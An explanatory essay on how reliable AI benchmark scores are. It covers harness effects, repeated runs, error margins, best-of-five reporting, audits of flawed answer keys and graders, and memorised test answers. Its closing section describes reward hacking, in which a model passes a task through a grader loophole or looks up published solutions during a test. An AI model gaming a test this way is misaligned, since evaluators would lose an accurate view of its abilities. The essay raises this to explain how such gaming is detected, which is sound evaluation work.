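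Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set version 4.0's eight-hour limit. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than the agents should need, then chose limits that were low enough to be practical but didn't affect the scores. The new limit should remove most of the gap that Buchanan and colleagues measured. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the maximum length.

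Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes exceeded both the time limit and the maximum response length. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its full run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer responses, so Sonnet 5's score of 12.4% may understate what it can do.

### Harness experiments with smaller effects

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much smaller differences between harnesses. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate and larger set of similar tasks. Every trial had a 15-minute limit.

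| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 |

For a given model, scores differed between harnesses by zero to eight points. Each task is worth two points, and chance could explain all of these differences except perhaps the largest, whose 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists fewer solved tasks than these percentages imply, which would make the largest difference ten points. Either way, the harness affected token use far more than scores, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

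Vats and Golev ran each combination of model and harness only once, so they couldn't compare the effect of changing the harness with the effect of running the test again. Liu and Han (2026) made that comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, from pass to fail or the reverse. Repeating the run in the same harness also changed 13%, and switching to a different model changed 26%. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall scores moved less.

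No harness was best for every model. Anthropic's Claude Code has the longest built-in instructions of the three harnesses and mini-SWE-agent is minimal, but the average difference between their scores was 0.2 points across four models and 445 tasks. Even for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic also makes, Claude Code led the other two by only about two points, which wasn't statistically significant.

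Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B. A likely reason is that, unlike Claude Code, it doesn't ask the model to continue when a response hits the maximum length. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than two points on the larger set.

The 0.2-point and 29.9-point figures conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different test conditions. Buchanan and colleagues measured the largest drops with OpenAI models under time limits that many trials reached. Liu and Han used other models and tasks, and few of their trials seem to have run out of time. Their result is the better guide when time limits are generous, but the larger figure shows that scores can drop much further when limits are tight.

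Some of the largest reported differences may come from a faulty connection between the harness and the test. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Code crashed because the containers lacked a small program it needed. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported that fixing this and similar problems raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A similar problem might also explain Vals AI's unusually low score for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

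### The connection to the model

A model can also lose points because of problems that occur before its answer reaches the harness. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies and got different scores for the same model. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers, and others rejected requests because of heavy traffic. One service ignored the effort setting, so a model scored the same at all three effort levels.

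The choice of interface can also affect a score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. On tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks, MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one. Outside testers who want to treat all models alike may use the standard interface and get a lower score.

Simpler tests are less sensitive to set-up. Epoch AI ran an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and degrees of randomness and got scores from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that range. Epoch AI also found that vendors' scores on this test matched those of independent testers. On SWE-bench Verified, an agentic coding test, it found that changing the harness moved scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

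### Running the same test again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The model DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% in one harness, but its individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A company that ran the test once could have honestly published any score in that range.

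These ranges compare the luckiest run with the unluckiest, so two ordinary runs usually differ by less. The standard deviation, a run's typical distance from the average, was about 1.5 points in the middle case, so two runs would differ by about 1.7 points on average. The models in this study are weaker than today's best, but newer ones vary too. When Liu and Han repeated their runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the score changed by 1.3 to 1.8 points, depending on the harness.

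Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting it to zero didn't make the runs identical. Small rounding differences in the computer's calculations can still change a token, and one different step may lead an agent to a very different result. In one example, two runs began with the same 93 tokens. The model then searched a single file in one run and a whole folder in the other, and only the run that searched the folder solved the task.

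Repeating a test makes small improvements easier to detect. The table shows how many full runs of each model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models. It assumes the middle standard deviation and the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Real difference | Runs of each model |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

A single run is therefore enough to show a ten-point improvement in a model, but not a two-point one. Liu and Han nearly read too much into a single run. In their second run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

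### Three error margins for one score

An early copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4%, plus or minus 2.2 points. The score comes from 371 successes in 445 trials, five for each of the 89 tasks. The right margin could be 2.2 points or almost three times as much, depending on what the reader wants to know.

The simplest calculation treats the trials as 445 tosses of the same biased coin. The standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary if someone repeated the whole exercise, depends on the success rate *p* and the number of trials *n*:

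```
standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)
               = √(0.834 × 0.166 / 445)
               = 0.0176, or 1.76 points
```

A 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, so this method gives about 3.5 points either way.

But the trials aren't independent. An agent that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so five attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of five tasks. In the extreme case, the agent either always or never solves a given task, so the four extra attempts add no information. The effective number of trials then falls from 445 to 89, and the same formula gives a margin of about 7.7 points.

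The published margin is smaller than both because, like the margins on version 4.0, it covers only run-to-run variation. If an agent passes a task five times out of five, that task adds nothing to the margin.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Data noise matters only to a reader who wants to know how good the model is at such work in general, not just on these 89 tasks. More attempts reduce prediction noise, but only more tasks reduce data noise.

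The published figure makes it possible to estimate the combined margin for GPT-5.5. A margin of 2.2 points implies that about 40% of the variation in the results comes from luck within tasks, and the other 60% from differences between tasks. Each part then needs its own sample size:

```
margin = 1.96 × √(0.138 × 0.6 / 89 + 0.138 × 0.4 / 445)
       = 0.064, or 6.4 points
```

Here 0.138 is 0.834 × 0.166, the total variation from the first formula. The four margins answer different questions:

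| Margin | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 2.2 points | New attempts at the same 89 tasks |
| 3.5 points | New attempts, on the false assumption that all 445 trials are independent |
| 6.4 points | New attempts at 89 other tasks of the same kind |
| 7.7 points | The same, if the agent always or never solves a given task |

Even the larger margins are calculated as if the tasks were a random sample of a wider kind of work. But the maintainers chose the tasks for difficulty and quality, so a customer's experience could differ from the score by more than any of these margins.

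Leaderboards don't always state what kind of error margin they report. The current Terminal-Bench page gives its top score as 83.8% with a margin of 1.2 points, while Snorkel AI's archived copy gives the same score with a margin of 2.3 points. The first is probably one standard error and the second a 95% margin. A reader who assumed both were the same kind of margin would think the first result was about twice as precise.

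### Whether 83.4% is better than 83.1%

In the early copy of the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 led Claude Fable 5 by 83.4% to 83.1%. With 445 trials each, those scores correspond to 371 and 370 successes, a difference of one trial.

The margins of 2.2 and 2.0 points combine to √(2.2² + 2.0²), or about 3.0 points. The difference is therefore 0.3 points, give or take 3.0, so either model could be ahead. Two equally good agents would score at least 0.3 points apart about 84% of the time.

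This calculation covers only new attempts at the same tasks. To draw a conclusion about terminal work in general, a tester also has to allow for the choice of tasks, which can only widen the margin. It would still be narrower than the two 6.4-point margins combined, because both agents attempted the same tasks. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears when a tester compares the agents task by task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends such paired comparisons because they can detect much smaller differences.

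In Snorkel AI's later copy, the order is reversed, with Fable 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.5 at 83.2%. Neither order is good evidence about which model is better. But GPT-6 Astra, at 87.4%, leads Fable 5 by 3.6 points, which is more than the combined margin of error of about 2.9, so it would probably still lead if the same test were repeated.

Close scores like these are common on the leaderboard. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, examined 26 agents on version 2.0 and treated the tasks as a sample. For 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacent agents, chance could explain the difference in score. It also found that treating all trials as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be, much as with the 3.5 and 6.4 points above.

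The same analysis supports the broad order of the ranking, so a reader can be fairly confident that an agent near the top is better than one near the bottom. Only 23% of the 325 possible pairs of agents were too close to separate. The post calls these pairs "statistically equivalent", which is too strong, because a test with more tasks might reveal real differences between them.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has fewer tasks, so its margins of error are wider. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. With three trials of each of the 66 tasks, the gap between first and third is six trials out of 198. If these runs vary as much as those on the official leaderboard, the margin of error on a difference between two models is between five and six points. The results therefore don't show that Kimi is better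 than the other two, but they suggest that it performs at a similar level.

### Picking the best of five runs

A vendor that runs a test several times can raise its score by publishing only the best run. The raw results that Willison analysed include five separate runs of a harness called CodeBrain-1 with GPT-5.3-Codex, each covering all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.4% |
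| 2 | 74.2% |
| 3 | 73.0% |
| 4 | 68.2% |
| 5 | 69.7% |
| Average | 70.5% |

The leaderboard uses the average, which put CodeBrain-1 seventh in Willison's ranking. Reporting only its best run would have added 3.7 points and moved it up to fifth, ahead of two agents with better or equal averages. The same choice would have added 3.6 points for Judy with Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 1.4 for the leader, Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose runs were more consistent.

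The size of the gain is predictable. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean. GPT-5.5's published margin implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for a single run through the 89 tasks. Choosing the best of several runs would then raise its 83.4% as follows:

| Runs to choose from | Average gain | Expected published score |
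|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 84.8% |
| 3 | 2.1 points | 85.5% |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 86.3% |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 87.3% |

If a vendor ran GPT-5.5 ten times and reported only the best score, that score would almost match GPT-6 Astra's official one without any improvement in the model. An outsider who repeated the test once would probably get about 83% and might suspect a different harness or a change to the model, when the gap came only from reporting the best run.

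Choosing the best result for each task separately raises the score far more. This measure, pass@5, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. It solved only 15.5% on all five. A customer who can easily check the results might care about the 52.9% figure, and one who needs the agent to work every time should care about the 15.5% figure.

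The official leaderboard and Anthropic average all trials on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which prevents both kinds of selection. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting, which can inflate a score as picking the best run does, though the gain shrinks with more trials at each setting.

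## Audits: wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Repeating a test averages out luck, but it can't correct a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer scores zero on that question every time, whoever runs the test. To find such errors, someone has to audit the benchmark's questions, answers and graders.

A faulty grader can make scores too low by rejecting correct work or too high by accepting wrong work. Auditors often start from the tasks that models fail, so they are more likely to find faults that lower scores.

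### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse then audited the 321 text-only questions in those subjects, using independent experts and one of its own agents. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

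FutureHouse put the share of contradicted answers at 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints several of its examples. One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objects that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't count as terrestrial matter in published research.

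Another benchmark question is how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials, with ampules meant for immediate use. FutureHouse also found that AI research tools often give the official answer because of a misleading slide online, so a model can earn this point by relying on a poor source.

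Some of the objections are weaker. One official answer relies on reports of adult snakeflies, which are predatory insects, feeding on nectar. FutureHouse couldn't find any such reports, but that doesn't prove none exist.

Phan and colleagues, who wrote the exam, responded with their own check of its biology, chemistry and health questions and report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Most of the gap between this figure and FutureHouse's 29% comes from how many experts must disagree before a question is counted. When Phan and colleagues counted a question if even one expert disagreed, the rate rose to 25%, just below the lower end of FutureHouse's range. The two checks also covered slightly different subjects, and FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published research, while Phan and colleagues measured disagreement among experts.

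Neither figure is the exact share of wrong answers, because experts and published papers can be wrong too. Both sides also had an interest in the result. FutureHouse was promoting the kind of tool it used for the audit. The exam's authors were defending their own work, so their 18% is hard to dismiss as an exaggeration.

### How the selection rule favoured wrong keys

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam used the contributor's answer to check whether a question stumped the leading models. If that answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly appeared to fail, so even an easy question could get into the exam.

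A rough calculation shows how much this rule can multiply errors. Suppose that 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that all of those were among the 13,000 questions that passed:

```
wrong keys submitted       = 0.03 × 70,000 = 2,100
share after the model test = 2,100 / 13,000 = 16%
```

The error rate rises from 3% to 16% because the rule removes most of the sound questions and keeps all the faulty ones. Phan and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the exam as a whole, which the rule could produce even if contributors were careful. The 3% is an assumption, though, and some of the 70,000 attempts may have been repeated tries at the same question.

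Human reviewers could have caught these errors later, but the organisers didn't require them to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes, and many questions at this level take longer.

### The highest score a perfect answerer could get

A model that answered every question correctly would still be marked wrong wherever the answer key is wrong. If 29% of the 321 chemistry and biology answers in the key are wrong, the model would be marked wrong on 93 questions and score 71%. Given FutureHouse's margin of error, its score could be anywhere from 67% to 75%.

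The ceiling depends on which estimate a reader accepts:

| Estimate | Wrong answers | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Exam authors | 18% | 82% |
| Exam authors, if one dissenting expert is enough | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse, contradicted answers only | 29% | 71% |
| FutureHouse, if every disputed answer is also wrong | about 50% | about 50% |

For the whole exam, the authors' figure of 15.4% wrong keys would limit a model that answers every question correctly to a score of about 85%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools, well below that limit, so wrong keys don't yet prevent the exam from measuring progress. But they account for up to 15 of the 35 points the model is missing.

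A score above the true ceiling would be a warning sign, because a model could only get one by reproducing some of the key's wrong answers. That would mean it had either made the same mistakes as the contributors or been exposed to the key.

### Alibaba's corrected version

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, including its Qwen team, tried to repair the entire exam in two stages (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). First, experts checked every question and answer, and several strong models attempted each question eight times to help identify suspicious ones. Then, for questions that seemed faulty but repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between them or combined them.

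The researchers kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which has no effect on scores, and many of the uncertain questions may be sound, so the 73% of questions that were revised or labelled uncertain can't all be counted as wrong.

One correction concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question is how often the second model accepts a token if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because small differences in computer calculations can cause a mismatch. The revised answer is exactly 100%, because the question is about the method in theory, not a particular computer.

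Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions from the original and corrected exams. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer the researchers changed.

| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
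| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

All the models gained, and none overtook another on the full exam, though Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Most models gained about 26% as much on the full exam as on the changed questions, which implies that the researchers changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions.

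The changed questions were also fairly easy. After the corrections, Grok 4.1 scored 43.1% on them, but 29.0% on the whole exam. One would expect this if wrong keys had let easy questions past the model test. The gap could also arise because the researchers consulted models' answers when making the corrections, so the new keys may favor answers that models tend to give.

Wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the corrections, because some confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

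Alibaba sells its own models and could have gained from a revision that favoured them. The results show no sign of such bias, since its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full exam, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek V3.2. But the new version does make misleading comparisons possible, because a vendor can appear to gain eight points or more by reporting its HLE-Verified score next to a rival's score on the original exam.

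### SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks use tests in place of a conventional answer key. On SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a bug in a real software project, and the grader runs tests written mostly by the project's developers. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so other fixes that work equally well can fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (27.6%). OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be seriously flawed.

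| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A correct fix that used a different name would fail. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three faults that the original developer fixed together, but the description covers only one.

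The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests make models fail, so faulty tasks are much more common in that group. For the other 362 tasks, o3's repeated successes prove that the tests accept at least one solution, but a test that is too lenient would also let o3 pass.

The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, so at least about 16.4% of the full 500 are flawed, even if every other task is sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites the group's earlier estimate of 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, but they missed many of the flaws.

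If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit, the record was 80.9%, less than three points below that limit. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model could still pass some of them by guessing a function name or reproducing the original fix from memory. Near 83.6%, a higher score may therefore reflect lucky guesses or memorization more than skill.

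### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. The startup Datacurve had published an audit of SWE-bench Pro in May, along with its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each solution worked. SWE-bench Pro's graders rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

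Datacurve used a random sample, so its result is easier to apply to the whole benchmark than the result of OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified audit. Datacurve also checked both passes and failures. But 30 tasks is a small sample, however many times models attempt them, and Datacurve relied on an AI judge without human reviewers.

VentureBeat adds the two error rates and concludes that about a third of the verdicts were wrong. That is correct only if both rates are shares of all trials. If 24% is instead the share of correct solutions that the graders rejected, and 8.5% the share of wrong solutions they accepted, the overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%.

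Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with a competitor, but it published its data so that others could check them. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of DeepSWE's 113 reference solutions through the benchmark's own grader. All 113 failed at first because his set-up lacked a piece of software. After he fixed this, four still failed, even when he reran them one at a time.

Kim couldn't tell whether those four tasks were broken, had unreliable tests or had changed since Datacurve built them. His result is consistent with Datacurve's low error rates, because a random sample of 30 tasks has about a 29% chance of missing all four. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so Datacurve could easily have run it before release.

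OpenAI's July audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, was much larger. OpenAI ran an automated filter on all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

| Step | Tasks | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated filter flags a possible fault | 286 | 39.1% |
| AI agents and a researcher judge the task broken | 200 | 27.4% |
| Software engineers judge the task broken | 249 | 34.1% |

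Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of tasks are flawed. This is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. The estimate could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

If 30% of these tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but the best score is 80.3%, equivalent to solving 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 tasks as sound, so at least 105 of the successes were on broken ones. Some of those have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes. But the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so models must also have passed tasks with other faults, such as a requirement missing from the description. They may have guessed the requirement or remembered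 the original fix.

A broken task can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so subtracting 30% from 100% doesn't give a reliable ceiling for SWE-bench Pro. Readers also can't correct a vendor's score by adding a fixed number of points.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome too. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) reports that the audit appeared as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The 80.3% matches the score Anthropic had reported for Claude Mythos 5, so OpenAI was rejecting a test on which a competitor did very well. But OpenAI had to retract its own advice to reject the test, and Datacurve had independently found similar faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before the audit for a different reason: some models had copied solutions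 from the projects' histories.

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks. No organisation that has published figures on this benchmark's quality is neutral.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Buchanan and colleagues, who worked on Terminal-Bench, audited version 2.0 with automated checks and an AI judge. They found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). Buchanan also led the work on version 2.1, which contains the repairs.

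Besides the nine tasks whose outside software or websites had changed, Terminal-Bench's maintainers list eight that didn't provide enough time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, a task about speeding up a database query asked for PostgreSQL, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect.

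Some of the 28 tasks were not solved by any agent on version 2.0, but every task on version 2.1 has been solved by at least one agent. In failed trials on the 28 tasks, agents used 28.8% of their tokens on work that would have been solvable without the faults.

The repairs raised scores by up to 12 points, but the order of the 19 agents in the study hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It depends on the number of agents, *n*, and on how many places each agent moves, *d*:

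```
correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))
0.958       = 1 − 6 × 48 / (19 × 360)
```

The squared moves add up to about 48, which would happen if, for example, 12 of the 19 agents each moved two places and the other seven stayed where they were.

The old ranking therefore reliably shows whether an agent is near the top or the bottom, even though almost a third of the tasks had faults. It is less useful for choosing between closely ranked agents. Vendors' launch tables usually compare a few leading models, and a shift of two places could move a model from first to third.

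### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Faults matter less if readers know which tasks have them. In Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, the proposed rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail", a record that would accompany every published score. It would contain:

- the results of any audit, including how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions omit
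- steps taken to limit and detect leaks of the tasks or solutions
- the remaining uncertainty
- a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks, if one exists

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to vendors' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't say then how it had chosen or checked the tasks, and outsiders can't audit the score.

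OpenAI's two audits fall short of the proposal because the company published overall findings but no labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can remove the 249 broken tasks from SWE-bench Pro and recalculate the scores. Terminal-Bench's maintainers published a breakdown of their repairs by task, and Zhai and colleagues released labels for every question in Humanity's Last Exam, so an audit trail is feasible for both a coding test and a set of exam questions.

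Expert labour is the largest cost of an audit. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified required at least 828 reviews, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro required 1,430. When SWE-bench Verified was first assembled, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, about 5,100 reviews in total, and many flaws still got through. A university group could hardly afford this much reviewing for every new version of a test. AI agents can do part of the work more cheaply, but in the SWE-bench Pro audit they found 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers.

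A second score takes little work if the tester has saved the result of each task, because no model has to run again. But it will be less precise, since removing 249 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks would widen the margin of error from the choice of tasks by about 23%. A second score would also give vendors another choice of which number to publish, so the rule would work only if they had to publish both.

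Openness can also expose test material. If the maintainers of SWE-bench Verified listed every hidden requirement, the pylint task would become fair, but the name `get_annotation` could also end up in the training data of future models. For a test with unpublished tasks, such as ARC-AGI-2, a complete public record would reveal the tasks that the maintainers are trying to protect. They could let an outside auditor inspect the tasks and publish only the number of faults, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

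## Memory probes and run records: contamination and cheating

A model that learned the name `get_annotation` in training could pass the pylint task even though the task description never mentions that name. Auditing the task can't show whether a model did so, because the task is the same whether or not the model has seen the answer. Investigators have to question the model or read the record of its test run.

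They look for four separate problems:

| Problem | What happens | How investigators look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | The model learned a task's answer before the test | Question the model about the task, or compare scores on public and hidden tasks |
| Answers found during the test | The model finds a published answer on the web or in the files that come with the task | Read the run record, or block the source and repeat the test |
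| Reward hacking | The model passes through a loophole, without the skill the task was meant to test | Read the run record, or try to trick the grader |
| Cheating by submitters | The people who submit a result change the test or give their agent the answers | Inspect the agent's software and settings |

Contamination and cheating overlap, since looking up a solution counts as reward hacking on Terminal-Bench. Responsibility differs, though, because a vendor may not know that its model memorised or looked up an answer, while submitters control what they put into their own agent.

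### Fixes that models remember from training

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it also tested whether models had memorised the fixes. The benchmark takes its tasks from public software projects, and many AI companies train their models on code from such projects.

For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the correct fix and the tests, then had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, and whether the signs of contamination were "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

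All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI published an example for each:

- GPT-5.2 saw a task's ID and part of its description, which said that a login function in the web framework Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix, which also covers a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
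- Gemini 3 Flash saw only a task's ID and produced the fix down to the line numbers.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because nobody could work out line numbers from an ID. A good programmer might guess most of the Django fix from the hint, but the part about the password would be harder to guess. The Opus example is weaker than OpenAI suggests. The comment and the code below it were in Astropy until the fix deleted them, so any model that takes the test can read them in the files it receives. Opus had clearly learned Astropy's code, but the example doesn't prove that it had learned the fix.

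OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination, but it says GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning correctly linked that parameter to a later version of Django. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score. Some may have been lucky guesses, and memory may have helped on easier tasks, so the effect of memory on the score could be smaller or larger.

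The same procedure found much less contamination on SWE-bench Pro. The cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

Benchmark makers can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their test files so that AI companies can find those files and remove them from their training data. A model that can recite the string has probably trained on a file containing it. OpenAI recommends strict use of canary strings and password protection for published test data. But a canary string protects only the copies that contain it. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified were on GitHub, where the projects publish their code, before the benchmark existed, and a blog post about a task may leave the string out.

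Even clear proof that a model has seen the tasks doesn't show how many points it gained, because it might have solved them anyway. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. But popular projects are probably both easier for models to work with and more common in training data, so memorised fixes may not explain all of that difference. Measuring the gain directly would require a version of the same model that hadn't seen the tasks, which vendors don't offer.

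### Public and hidden puzzles

Testers can also look for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on public and hidden tasks. If the two sets are equally hard, a much higher public score suggests the model has seen the public tasks. In an early example from 2024, ARC Prize tested five systems on the public and semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (*Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*).

| System | Public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles | Difference |
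|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | +1 point |
| icecuber, a winner from 2020 | 39% | 17% | −22 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | −7 points |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | −4 points |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | −3.5 points |

Contamination may explain Claude 3.5's fall from 21% to 14%, since ARC Prize noted that many models had trained on GitHub data, which includes the public solutions. It also listed three other possible reasons: the sets were small, some systems may have been tuned to the public examples, and the public puzzles may have been easier.

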